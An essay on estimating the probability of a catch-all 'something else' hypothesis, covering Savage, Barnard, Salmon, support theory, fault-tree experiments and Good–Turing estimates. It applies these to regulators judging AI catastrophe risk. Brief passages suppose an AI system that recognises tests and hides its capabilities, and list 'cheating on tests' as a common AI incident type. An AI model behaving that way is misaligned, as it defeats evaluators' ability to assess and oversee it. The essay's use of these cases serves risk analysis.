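Giving a range for the remainder assumes that its probability can be estimated, which some statisticians and philosophers doubt. They accept that a catch-all hypothesis ("something not on this list"), such as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" entry, makes any list complete. But they object that a catch-all doesn't describe anything, so nobody can say how probable any outcome would be if it were true.

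### Savage's "something else"

The argument goes back to a discussion among statisticians in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, 1962). George Barnard pointed out that probabilities add up to one only if the list of hypotheses covers every possibility. Statisticians make them add up to one by normalisation, which means dividing the weight of each hypothesis by the total. If hypotheses are missing, the total is wrong, and so is every probability calculated from it. Barnard thought no one could ever list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data.

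Leonard Savage replied that one can always add "something else" to the list. He admitted that the probability of any particular observation given "something else" would be vague, but thought "something else" was itself usually very improbable. Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else", and said nobody knows it.

Dennis Lindley took the probabilities at the end of an analysis to assume that the truth was among the hypotheses suggested so far. If somebody had a new idea tomorrow, he would add it. Another participant objected that the new idea's probability would then jump from zero to a positive number. Lindley said it wouldn't, because he kept back a small probability ε for other hypotheses. Barnard answered that ε could be anything up to 1, and that "choice of letter has an emotional significance" (mathematicians usually write ε for something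 tiny). Lindley said he didn't care what ε was as long as it wasn't 1. Barnard replied that the probabilities then couldn't be normalised, because that requires a value for ε, which nobody had given.

Barnard's arithmetic is right. If a hypothesis has a probability of one third given that the list is complete, its actual probability is (1 − ε)/3, where ε is the catch-all's probability after the evidence. The hypothesis's actual probability could therefore be anything from almost zero to one third.

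He added that two such thirds are not comparable if they come from different lists. If one AI developer reported a listed risk of 2% from nine scenarios and another reported 2% from ninety, a regulator would have no reason to treat the two systems alike.

Lindley held that all probabilities are conditional on something, and said he would bet at 2 to 1 on something with a conditional probability of one third. Barnard replied that this made sense only if Lindley knew the condition was true. I. J. Good suggested a conditional bet, which is called off if the condition fails. This solution works for bets, but a regulator who approves an AI system because its list of dangers looks complete can't retroactively call off the approval after an unlisted danger has caused a catastrophe.

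Conditional answers are still fine for much of science. Savage's example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Californium might not have a melting point, for example because it turns straight into gas, but an experimenter can estimate one by assuming it does. If the assumption is wrong, the experiment may well reveal it, and little is lost.

### The missing likelihood

The philosopher Wesley Salmon located the difficulty in a specific term of Bayes' theorem. Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, writes the theorem for a set of competing theories $T_1$ to $T_k$ and a piece of evidence $E$. Leaving out the symbol for background knowledge, it is

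$$P(T_1 \mid E) = \frac{P(T_1)\,P(E \mid T_1)}{P(T_1)\,P(E \mid T_1) + \dots + P(T_k)\,P(E \mid T_k)}.$$

$P(T_1)$ is the prior of theory $T_1$, its probability before the evidence. $P(E \mid T_1)$ is its likelihood, the probability of the evidence $E$ if the theory is true. The theories must cover every possibility, so the last one, $T_k$, must include every theory that nobody has thought of yet. Abner Shimony called this the catch-all in 1970. Salmon considers its likelihood "utterly intractable". Working out what the catch-all predicts would mean predicting the future of science.

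Salmon's astronomical examples show why this is hard. In Galileo's time, the Copernican theory predicted the phases of Venus that Galileo saw, and the Ptolemaic theory ruled them out. But a moving Earth should also produce a yearly shift in the stars' positions, and nobody could detect one, which counted against Copernicus. Tycho Brahe's system, in which the other planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles a stationary Earth, accounted for both observations. An astronomer who knew only the first two theories could not have told from the words "none of the above" that the catch-all contained a theory that fitted the evidence so well.

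The same gap affects forecasts. The model-error calculation uses 10% as the yearly risk of catastrophe if the developer's model is unsound. This is also the probability of an outcome given an unspecified alternative, and Barnard and Salmon thought nobody had that kind of number.

The catch-all's prior is also hard to assess. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, notes that scientists can judge how plausible a theory is from features such as its simplicity and scope, but only once they know what the theory says. The history of science may justify a high prior for the catch-all in fundamental physics, where scientists have replaced many theories, but Romanovskiy doubts that it gives any definite figure for narrower questions, such as where syphilis came from.

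Some catch-alls do have a known likelihood. In one of Romanovskiy's examples, Mary takes a pregnancy test, and the only listed hypothesis is that she is pregnant. The catch-all is that she isn't, and the likelihood of a positive result under it is the test's false-positive rate, which one can measure by trying the test on many women known not to be pregnant. So one can estimate a catch-all's likelihood from data on enough cases that fall under it, without describing what it contains. No such data exist for AI systems with dangerous capabilities that were missing from everyone's list.

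Salmon's own solution is to compare theories in pairs. Two theories on the same list have the same denominator in Bayes' theorem, so it cancels:

$$\frac{P(T_1 \mid E)}{P(T_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(T_1)\,P(E \mid T_1)}{P(T_2)\,P(E \mid T_2)}.$$

A comparison of two listed hypotheses leaves out the catch-all, and it is enough for a scientist choosing between two theories or a developer deciding which of two listed pathways deserves more safeguards. It doesn't help determine whether the total risk is within the 3% limit, because the total includes the catch-all. Rowbottom makes a similar point about science in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, arguing that doing better than the known rivals is no reason to think a theory is close to the truth, unless there are also grounds for thinking that no serious rival is missing.

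### Why a tiny prior may not be enough

*Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) shows that leaving out "something else" can give a badly wrong answer even when it is very improbable. Savage's fallback, that "something else" is usually very improbable, therefore does not guarantee that leaving it out gives nearly the right answer.

In one thought experiment, an urn holds a quadrillion balls, and there are 26 theories about its contents, named A to Z. A series of coin flips has decided which theory is true, so A has a probability of about 1/2, B about 1/4, and so on down to Z, at about 1 in 67 million. If A is true, every ball is marked "A" except one, which is marked "Z". Theories B to Y work the same way with their own letters. If Z is true, every ball is marked "Z".

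Now somebody draws a ball at random and it has a "Z". Theory Z is now almost certainly true, and the probability of A falls from 1/2 to about 3 in 100 million. (The paper prints 3 in 10 million, but its inputs give the smaller figure.) An analyst who had left out X, Y and Z because together they had only about a 1 in 10 million chance would still put A at 1/2, which is too high by a factor of more than 10 million.

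Fitelson and Thomason conclude that one can ignore unknown theories only if it is certain that none of them would make the evidence very probable, or if at least one known theory already makes the evidence reasonably probable. They suspect that often neither condition held in the history of science.

An unexplained AI incident could easily be like the "Z" ball. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a developer's list of dangerous capabilities is incomplete, and the system then does something that would have a 1 in 10,000 chance if the list were complete. If the same behaviour would have a 10% chance with an incomplete list, the probability that the list is incomplete rises to 91%, but if it would be just as unlikely with an incomplete list, the probability stays at 1%. A small prior is therefore reassuring only while the system behaves roughly as the listed hypotheses predict.

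### Making room for a new hypothesis

In *New theory about old evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) accept that the catch-all has no definite prior or likelihood, and develop a method called open-minded Bayesianism that works without them. They treat a hypothesis as a set of probability functions, each of which gives a probability to every possible observation. The catch-all is the set of all functions that belong to no listed hypothesis. It doesn't specify which of these functions to use, so it gives no single probability for the evidence.

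Their method has two modes. In the "silent" mode, every probability is conditional on the true hypothesis being on the list, much as Lindley proposed. In the "vocal" mode, the equations include the catch-all but use symbols instead of numbers, $\tau$ for its prior and $x$ for its likelihood. They recommend using the silent mode until someone proposes a new hypothesis. One then splits the catch-all into the new hypothesis and a smaller catch-all, keeping the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities the same. The philosopher John Earman had called this "shaving off".

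Their example is a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion, in a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, in a careless one. If she thought the two equally likely beforehand, she should now think a careless kitchen about 3 million times as likely as a careful one. But five positives would be surprising even in a careless kitchen, so she thinks of a new explanation, that the test strips may be contaminated, in which case every test comes out positive.

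Wenmackers and Romeijn give no number for the catch-all. The priors below are invented, to show what happens if the inspector does give one.

| Hypothesis | Chance of five positives | Prior before she thinks of the strips | Prior afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful kitchen | 1 in 10 billion | 30% | 30% |
| Careless kitchen | 0.032% | 30% | 30% |
| Contaminated strips | 100% | Inside the catch-all | 30% |
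| Catch-all | Unknown | 40% | 10% |

Contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as likely as a careless kitchen, because the two explanations have equal priors and their likelihood ratio is 1/0.00032, or 3,125. The inspector can calculate this without knowing anything about the catch-all.

For the absolute probabilities she does need the catch-all's likelihood $x$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Before she thought of the strips, the probability of a careless kitchen was

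$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.00032}{0.3 \times 0.00032 + 0.4x},$$

ignoring the tiny term for a careful kitchen. This is nearly 100% if $x$ is 0 and about 0.02% if $x$ is 1, so the only honest interval covered almost everything. With the strips on the list, their probability is between 75% and 99.97%. The interval is much narrower because a listed hypothesis now explains the evidence well, which is one of Fitelson and Thomason's two conditions.

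The starting figure of 40% is not entirely arbitrary, because the catch-all must start with more than a third of the probability if the new hypothesis is to get the same prior as each of the two old ones. Earman worried that shaving each new theory's prior off the catch-all would leave less and less for later theories. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by never fixing $\tau$, but then the inspector can report only ratios and conditional probabilities, a limitation they openly accept. Their method explains well how to learn from a new idea, but using it means conceding Barnard's main point.

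### Reverse Bayesianism and its limits

Economists have reached a similar rule from assumptions about how people choose between options. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, study awareness growth, the change in a person's beliefs when they conceive of a possibility they hadn't considered. If the person's choices before and after the discovery satisfy the assumptions, the events they already knew about keep their relative likelihoods.

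The rule doesn't determine how much probability a new possibility should get, as Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) note in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*. Suppose analysts find a new pathway to catastrophe in the AI system with a listed risk of 2%, and judge the pathway's risk to be 1% a year. If their model had no catch-all, the total rises from 2% to 2.98%. If it already included a remainder of 3.06% (from the experts' total of 5%), and the new pathway was part of that remainder, the remainder shrinks to about 2.1% and the total stays at 5%. This is more sensible than applying a fixed margin ratio, which raises the total whenever someone finds a pathway. But the analysts still have to judge the 1% separately.

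A discovery can also change how the old possibilities compare. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2018), in a later paper also called *Reverse Bayesianism*, extend the theory to discoveries that rule out some situations people had thought possible. Steele and Stefánsson go further and argue that rationality doesn't generally require keeping the old ratios, and that the rule is compelling only under the assumptions its advocates make.

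Suppose analysts think phishing and software flaws are equally likely to let attackers into a network. They then realise, for the first time, that an AI could hold a live phone call in the voice of the victim's boss. That makes phishing more dangerous but doesn't affect software flaws, so the one-to-one ratio should change, contrary to the rule. A defender of the rule could say that the analysts also learned some evidence, and that the rule covers only the growth in awareness. Steele and Stefánsson argue that awareness growth blurs the line between old and new commitments, and that reply would be hard to resist here. Romanovskiy agrees that the rule has exceptions but thinks it can still form part of a general procedure for revising beliefs.

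### Reporting an interval

If nobody can defend a single probability for the remainder, an analyst can report the range of values that the evidence doesn't exclude. The philosopher Henry Kyburg discusses the general technique, applying Bayes' theorem to a set of probability functions, in *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning* (1993). He observes that there is no dispute about simple urn problems, where everyone agrees on the prior probabilities. Starting from a set is more controversial because most Bayesians want a person to start with one coherent probability function, so Kyburg describes the use of sets as not really Bayesian in the programmatic sense.

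Using the experts' range for the total, a report on the regulator's example might put the listed risk at 2% a year, the remainder between 0.5% and 8.2%, and the total between 2.5% and 10%. Such a report gives no best guess, and a reader who takes the midpoint of 6.25% adds a judgement that the experts didn't make.

Averaging the probability functions in the set can also cause errors. Kyburg warns that two events may be independent under each function but not under their average. Similarly, when analysts estimate two stages of an attack from one benchmark, multiplying the average chances can understate the chance that both stages succeed.

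Anyone who gives the catch-all a range of probabilities has to justify the endpoints. If its prior and likelihood could both be anything from 0 to 1, the interval would run from 0 to 100% and no evidence could narrow it. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, a paper on whether scientists should believe their best theories, tentatively argues that when the evidence doesn't settle whether good alternatives are missing, a scientist may reasonably be optimistic or pessimistic, or use a vague range. That freedom is tolerable for scientists who hold different theories, but developers would use it to be optimistic about their own products.

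### What clean test results do to the remainder

Suppose the developer runs a thorough set of tests for the listed capabilities, finds nothing, and can justify cutting the listed risk from 2% to 0.2%. If none of the tests bears on the remainder, it is still 3.06%. The total falls from 5% to

$$1 - (1 - 0.002)(1 - 0.0306) \approx 3.25\%,$$

which is over the limit. The remainder's share of the total has risen from about 60% to 94%. More tests of the same kind can't get the system approved, because the remainder is above 3% by itself.

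A similar effect limits how confident scientists can become in a theory by eliminating its rivals. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* explains that when a theory is eliminated, its probability goes to all the remaining hypotheses, including the catch-all. If the best theory and the catch-all start out equally probable, and no evidence counts against the catch-all, the best theory's probability can never rise above about 50%.

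The 3.25% assumes that clean results are equally likely whether or not the system has a dangerous unlisted capability, and that the remainder stays fixed. An analyst who kept the experts' total at 5% and subtracted the new listed risk would get a remainder of 4.8%, as if passing the tests had increased the system's unlisted risk. The experts would need to reconsider their total after seeing the results.

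The assumption of equal likelihood could be wrong in either direction. Clean results would lower the probability of the remainder if unlisted capabilities tend to accompany listed ones, or if the testing is open-ended enough to find capabilities nobody was looking for. They could raise it if the unlisted capability is the ability to recognise tests and hide what the system can do, because a system with that ability would be especially likely to pass.

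To see how much this matters, suppose the 3.06% consists of a 30.6% chance that the system has a dangerous unlisted capability and a 10% yearly chance of catastrophe if it does. Let $k$ be the probability of clean results with such a capability divided by their probability without one. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds of the capability by $k$:

| $k$ | Chance of an unlisted dangerous capability | Remainder | Total with a listed risk of 0.2% |
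|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.1% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.84 | 27.0% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 30.6% | 3.06% | 3.25% |
| 1.1 | 32.7% | 3.3% | 3.5% |

The system is approved if $k$ is below about 0.88, which isn't a demanding requirement. For example, $k$ would be 0.84, as in the table, if systems with an unlisted capability passed the tests 80% of the time and systems without one passed 95% of the time. So the claim that clean results can't get this system approved would be wrong if the tests were even slightly informative about unlisted capabilities.

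If the regulator needs an exact value for $k$, this only moves the problem, because $k$ contains the catch-all's likelihood, which nobody knows. But if the evidence supported a range for $k$ from 0.5 to 1.1, the regulator could report a total between 2.0% and 3.5%, and would know that the decision depended on how well the tests detect capabilities they weren't designed to find. Researchers could study that directly by training some systems to have a dangerous skill and counting how often testers who don't know about it find it. However, the researchers could only plant skills they had already thought of.

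## Can experts judge what a list leaves out?

The experts' total of 5% in the regulator's example depends on their judgement of risks that no model describes. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how well people make such judgements, often by removing items from a list and checking how much probability people then give to "everything else". People usually give it too little. Researchers disagree about why, and it's unclear how far the error carries over to judgements about AI risk.

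### Removing branches from a fault tree

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people use a fault tree for a car that won't start. Heuer (1999) describes the results for experienced mechanics in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, published by the CIA. The full tree had seven branches: low battery charge, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". One group of mechanics imagined 100 such cases and divided them among the branches. Another group did the same with a tree missing three branches.

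The cases from the missing branches belonged under "all other problems". If the first group gave those three branches 40 cases in total (an invented figure), the second group should have added 40 cases to "all other problems". The actual increase was only half as large as it should have been, or 20 cases in this example. The other 20 would have gone to branches still on the tree. People who weren't mechanics did much worse.

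The experiment compared two groups' judgements with each other, not with garage records, so it shows that their answers were inconsistent but not which group was closer to the truth. It also asked people to divide up a fixed total of 100 cars that had failed to start, so any case they left out of "all other problems" had to be counted under another category. Nobody knows the total for an AI system, so a neglected cause may not be counted at all.

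The closest equivalent for AI is the completeness factor. In the regulator's example, listed causes carry a 2% risk, so if the true total is 5%, the factor is 0.4 and unlisted causes make up 60% of the risk. If experts estimated that share at half its true value, 30%, they would set the factor at 0.7 and estimate the total risk at 2%/0.7, or about 2.9%. The regulator would then approve a system whose true risk was well over the limit.

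*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for the error. People may not think of the missing causes, which psychologists call a problem of availability. They may also be unsure where a cause belongs, and put a corroded battery cable under "starting system", for example. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important, which would make a low figure for "all other problems" a sensible inference. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's cover story was, and separately watched people think of causes and sort causes into categories. They found that availability was a general problem and that ambiguous categories added to it, while trust in the tree explained none of the error.

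This suggests that warning experts that a list of AI dangers is incomplete won't help much, because they still have to think of what is missing. Ambiguity is probably less harmful in estimates of AI risk, since a danger that an expert counts under the wrong pathway is still in the total.

The mechanics had a big advantage over anyone judging AI, because most of the branches were faults that they repair for a living. Heuer thinks intelligence analysts would find it harder than the mechanics did to notice that important information is missing. Some gaps in AI risk models, such as ransom negotiation, resemble the missing branches because specialists already know about them. But experts can't recall a capability that no one has thought of, so to allow for one they have to rely on something else, such as how often similar lists have turned out to be incomplete.

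### How a description changes the probability

Tversky and Koehler (1994) offer a general explanation in *Support Theory*, arguing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from a natural cause" and "death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" describe the same event, but people give the longer description a higher probability. Support theorists call spelling out a description in this way "unpacking".

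In the theory, each description $A$ has some support $s(A)$, which is roughly how strong the case for it seems. When someone weighs $A$ against an alternative $B$, the judged probability of $A$ is

$$P(A,B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}.$$

Breaking a description into specific possibilities tends to increase its support, meaning how strong people think the evidence for it is. If there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities add up to 100%, because each is that possibility's support divided by the total support for both. With three or more, people judge each possibility against a vague "anything else", which gets less support than its parts would get separately. They therefore overestimate the probability of each possibility, and their estimates add up to more than 100%.

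In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested this by giving 59 doctors at Stanford the case of a 22-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen. Half of the doctors assigned probabilities to gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined average of 69%. Their average for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% in the short-list group.

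Doctors with the short list judged all other diagnoses together to be as likely as the two it named, while doctors with the long list judged them to be about 2.2 times as likely (69/31). None of the added diagnoses was obscure. Appendicitis, for example, is a standard suspicion for pain in that spot. The doctors with the short list clearly knew that it left out a lot, but they underestimated how much.

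Forgetting is only one cause. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv the case of a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each judged the probability of one of four outcomes, and the averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. These add up to 164%. The doctors surely hadn't forgotten that such a patient might live for five years, so mentioning an outcome seems to have been enough to make it look more likely.

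Redelmeier and colleagues argue that the experts had little reason to treat a question about an outcome as a hint that it was probable, because they knew other physicians were judging other outcomes. A hint should also inflate the answers when there are only two possibilities, and it didn't. Among 149 medical students, half judged the man's chance of surviving his stay in hospital and half judged his chance of dying there. Their average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%.

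The four averages from Tel Aviv were all higher than the frequencies in the medical literature, so a more detailed description doesn't necessarily lead to a more accurate estimate. Describing unlisted risks at length to correct their neglect may therefore not make estimates of them more accurate.

Descriptions can also affect decisions. Another 148 students read about a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache. When the text named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32% did. The remainder in an AI risk estimate could similarly look small if a developer calls it "other risks" and large if a critic gives a page of examples.

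### Whether expertise helps

Knowing the subject helps somewhat. Mechanics did better than non-mechanics. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, another study of incomplete fault trees, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust enough for the missing causes. This fits Russo and Kolzow's explanation, because an expert can recall more of those causes. The advantage would probably be smaller for AI capabilities that are new to everyone.

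Experience in judging what a list leaves out may not make people any better at it. Hill (2012) studied this in *Cognition in the woods* with 32 people who had planned an average of about 26 searches for missing persons. Search planners divide the map into segments and give each one a probability. They also give a probability to the "rest of the world", which means anywhere outside the search area.

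Hill showed the planners a map for a fictional case of a missing deer hunter. They first estimated the probability that the hunter was in the search area and the probability that the hunter was anywhere else in the world. Half of them then considered five segments of the search area one by one, and the other half considered five routes by which the hunter could have left it. Then everyone estimated the two overall probabilities again.

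| What the planners considered in between | Rest of the world, before | Rest of the world, after |
|---|---|---|
| Five segments inside the search area | 16% | 14% |
| Five routes out of the search area | 19% | 22% |

The difference between the groups was statistically significant but small, and only 11 of the 32 planners raised their probability for the possibility they had just considered in detail. The most experienced planners were no less likely to do so. The effect may have been smaller than with the Stanford doctors because Hill asked the same people twice, and by the second time they had already committed to a figure.

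A few percentage points can still matter in a search. According to Hill, the most common reason for not finding a lost person in reasonable time is that the person left the search area and the planners extended it too late. Planners raise the probability of the rest of the world after each unsuccessful search, but if it starts low, it takes more searches to become high. Suppose, for illustration, that each search has a 70% chance of finding a person who is in the area. If the planners start at 18% for the rest of the world, one failed search raises it to 42% and a second to 71%. If they start at 5%, it rises to 15%, then 37%, and reaches 66% only after a third failed search.

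An AI developer could make the same mistake after several tests find nothing dangerous. If its testers initially underestimated the risk from dangers the tests don't cover, they will start looking for those dangers later than they should.

### Random errors as an alternative explanation

Costello and Watts (2012) argue in *Surprisingly Rational* that people basically follow the rules of probability but make random errors. In their model, someone estimates a probability by counting remembered cases, and has a small chance $d$ of misreading each one. If the true probability is $P$, the average estimate is

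$$P(1-d) + (1-P)d = P + d - 2dP.$$

Random errors don't cancel out when people estimate how often a rare event happens, because there are far more non-cases to mistake for cases than the other way around. Estimates below 50% are therefore too high on average, and estimates above 50% are too low.

The model predicts some of the same results as support theory. If people estimate the probabilities of $n$ separate parts of an event, the sum of their estimates exceeds their estimate for the whole event by $(n-1)d$ on average. With $d$ at 5% and four parts, the difference is 15 percentage points, even though nobody has forgotten anything. When there are only two possibilities, the errors cancel and the estimates add up to 100%. Costello and Watts also found other combinations of estimates in which the noise should cancel, and in two experiments people's answers, combined in those ways, came very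 close to what probability theory requires.

Noise probably explains only part of the excess over 100% in the heart attack results. For four outcomes that cover every possibility, the model predicts a sum of $1 + 2d$, so a sum of 164% would require $d$ to be 32%. But average estimates in this model can never be lower than $d$, and the average for dying in hospital was 14%. That limits $d$ to 14% and the sum to 128%, below the study's 95% confidence interval of 134% to 194%. Each average came from only about 13 doctors, so this test isn't decisive.

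For AI, the two theories differ most in what they imply about small probabilities. Support theory suggests that people give too little weight to a vague remainder, while the noise model implies that they overestimate anything rare. With $d$ at 1%, experts would on average estimate a true total of 2% as about 3%. If they judged nine pathways separately and someone added up the answers, the average estimate of the same 2% would be about 11%.

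Nobody has memories of AI catastrophes to count, so these exact figures shouldn't be taken seriously, but the general worry is reasonable. Most of the experiments involved possibilities with probabilities between 15% and 70%, while the regulator cares about the difference between 2% and 3%. When the true figure is that close to zero, an estimate can be too high by much more than it can be too low.

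A regulator should therefore be wary of applying a standard correction, which would assume that AI experts neglect unlisted capabilities as much as the mechanics neglected car faults, and that noise doesn't push the experts' estimates the other way. The mechanics added only half of what they should have, so the correction would double the experts' remainder. Their range for the total would go from 2.5–10% to 3–18%, and even the lowest estimate would reach the limit.

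### Human and simulated experts on AI

Estimates about AI are harder still because experts often have to judge systems more capable than any they have seen. In SaferAI's study of ransomware attacks on smaller firms, Murray and colleagues found that the nine human experts' estimates of how much AI would help attackers varied more as the benchmark task got harder. The estimates varied most for quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers. The experts also differed a lot in how confident they were about assessing their own uncertainty.

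The language model that played cybersecurity specialists gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but often gave lower estimates for quantities. It estimated a lower total risk, and the gap between it and the humans grew with task difficulty. It also expressed less uncertainty than the humans, especially at high levels of AI capability.

The human pattern seems more sensible, because someone who has to extrapolate further should usually be less sure of the answer. The simulated specialists' ranges may be narrower partly because one model played all of them, so they had the same knowledge and probably the same blind spots. If a simulated panel put the total risk in the regulator's example between 2.2% and 2.8%, the system would appear to pass comfortably, but only because the panel's range was too narrow.

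However, there are no outcomes yet to show whose ranges were better, and a wide range can also be wrong. The comparison covers one scenario and 2025 language models, and newer models may do better. It also concerns steps in a scenario already on the list, so it is only indirect evidence of how either group would judge an omission.

### Getting a better judgement

Experts could estimate the total risk before they see the list, mainly to avoid anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to whatever number one starts from. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, another chapter of Heuer's book, describes an experiment in which people estimated the percentage of United Nations members that are in Africa. Those who started from 10% gave an average answer of 25%, and those who started from 65% gave 45%. The starting numbers were arbitrary, but they moved people's answers about 36% of the way towards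 them. If a listed risk of 2% had the same effect, an expert who would have put the total at 3.5% would instead say about 2.95%, and the system would pass.

Hiding the 2% prevents that. Warning people about anchoring isn't enough, since the chapter reports that such biases persist even when people know about them and try to compensate. But without any list, experts are judging a short, vague description, and support theory predicts that their total will be too low. If they see the list afterwards, they may barely revise their answer, as Hill's planners barely revised theirs. It would be better to have one group judge the total without a list and a separate group judge it after seeing the pathways. The difference between their totals would show the regulator how much the answer depends on the presentation.

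Asking for frequencies instead of probabilities may also help. Tversky and Koehler found that when people estimated frequencies, the sum of their separate judgements exceeded their judgement of the whole by less. Assessors could ask an expert how many of 1,000 systems like this one would cause a catastrophe within a year, instead of asking for a percentage. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it's unlikely to solve the problem. The mechanics were asked about 100 cars, and they still added only half of what they should have.

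A second group could search for omissions before anyone judges the remainder. Redelmeier and colleagues give doctors similar advice, which is to unpack broad categories and compare possibilities described in comparable detail. Their experiment with the Stanford doctors shows that naming the missing diagnoses changes the estimate, but not that a second group would have found them, because the researchers supplied the names. METR's reviewers found an omission in Anthropic's report themselves, which is a more realistic example of such a search.

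People who search for omissions probably shouldn't also assign the probabilities. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* reports that when CIA analysts work through an unlikely scenario in detail, they usually take it a little more seriously afterward. Someone who has spent a month studying a new way a catastrophe could happen may well overestimate its probability. Even after a good search, someone still has to judge what both groups missed.

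Scoring experts on questions with known answers is a good way to detect overconfidence. In experiments cited in the same chapter, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, but 40 to 50% of the ranges missed it. A test asking for 98% ranges on 20 questions would almost certainly catch anyone this overconfident. A well-calibrated expert has less than a 1% chance of missing more than two, while someone who misses 45% of the time has about a 99.9% chance of missing that many.

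A regulator could give more weight to the experts who pass. But these questions test whether people know the limits of their knowledge about a quantity that is already defined. A person could be excellent at that and still be unable to judge how many dangerous capabilities are missing from a list. The results above don't show whether people who are good at one tend to be good at the other.

Tests on incomplete lists would be more relevant. SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios could be used for a simple version of the car experiment. One group of cybersecurity specialists would estimate the harm from all nine, and another would estimate it from only six of them and an entry for "all other cyberattacks". If the second group's figure for that entry was much lower than the first group's total for the three missing scenarios, the regulator would have direct evidence that the kind of experts it relies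 on neglect what a list leaves out. The experiment would still cover only attacks that somebody had already thought of.

Testing experts on old lists with real omissions would come closer to the actual problem. Researchers could show experts the accident causes in the Reactor Safety Study, ask how much of the risk they think it missed, and compare their answers with what happened later. But nuclear engineers already know about Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, so the test would need more obscure systems, or experts from other fields, who would know less about what could go wrong. A language model trained only on text from before the missed events would avoid hindsight, but its score would be evidence about the model's judgement rather than human experts' judgement.

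## Can past surprises show how much is still unseen?

A record of past incidents gives some evidence of how many kinds of incident are still unseen. The more of its entries are one-offs rather than repeats, the more there probably is left to find. Statisticians turned this idea into formulas in the 1950s, and biologists use them to estimate how many species they have yet to catch. People are bad at guessing what a list leaves out, so it helps that the formulas don't rely on such guesses. Whether they work for AI depends on what the record of AI surprises looks like.

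### The chance that the next incident is new

Suppose a public log holds 40 AI incidents of 13 types. Six types occurred once, three occurred twice, two occurred three times, one occurred four times, and the most common, cheating on tests, occurred 18 times. How likely is the next incident to be of a type that isn't in the log?

Take one incident out of the log and ask whether it would have been new to someone who knew only the other 39. The answer is yes for the 6 incidents whose type occurred once, and no for the other 34. So about 6 in 40 incidents, or 15%, are new relative to the rest. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good (the statistician who suggested a conditional bet to Barnard and Lindley) published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. With $N$ incidents and $f_1$ types seen exactly once,

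$$P(\text{next incident is new}) \approx \frac{f_1}{N}.$$

Let $p_x$ be the chance that any given incident is of type $x$. After $N-1$ incidents, type $x$ is still unseen with probability $(1-p_x)^{N-1}$, so the chance that the next incident is of a new type is on average $\sum_x p_x(1-p_x)^{N-1}$. The expected number of types seen exactly once in $N$ incidents is $\sum_x N p_x(1-p_x)^{N-1}$, and dividing by $N$ gives the same expression. The estimate therefore matches, on average, the chance of a new type after $N-1$ incidents rather than $N$. This makes it slightly too high on average, by at most $1/N$, or 2.5 percentage points with 40 incidents.

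The obvious alternative, estimating each type's probability by its share of the log, leaves no probability for types not yet observed, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) points out. A risk model with no entry for "other" also leaves out this probability.

Random error is a bigger problem than the bias. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimator's worst-case mean squared error at about 0.62/$N$. For 40 incidents, its square root is about 12 percentage points, nearly as large as the 15%. Reducing that to one point would take about 6,200 incidents.

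*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof by Mossel and Ohannessian that no estimator can keep the ratio of estimate to truth close to 1 for every possible distribution, however much data there is. An estimate of 1% when the truth is 0.1% is off by only 0.9 percentage points but overstates the risk tenfold, and regulators of catastrophic risk care about the tenfold error.

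A related formula, from Good and Toulmin, predicts how many new types will turn up in a longer search. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) applies it to the naturalist Corbet's record of two years of trapping butterflies, in which he caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. If $f_k$ is the number of species caught $k$ times, the estimate for another two years is $f_1 - f_2 + f_3 - \dots$, or 75 new species. For the invented log, the same sum is 6 − 3 + 2 − 1 − 1, or 3 new types in the next 40 incidents. But if the most common type had occurred 19 times instead of 18, the last term would be added instead of subtracted, and the estimate would be 5. One more case of a familiar problem shouldn't raise the estimate by two, so the raw formula is unreliable on a log this small.

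### Bounds instead of an estimate

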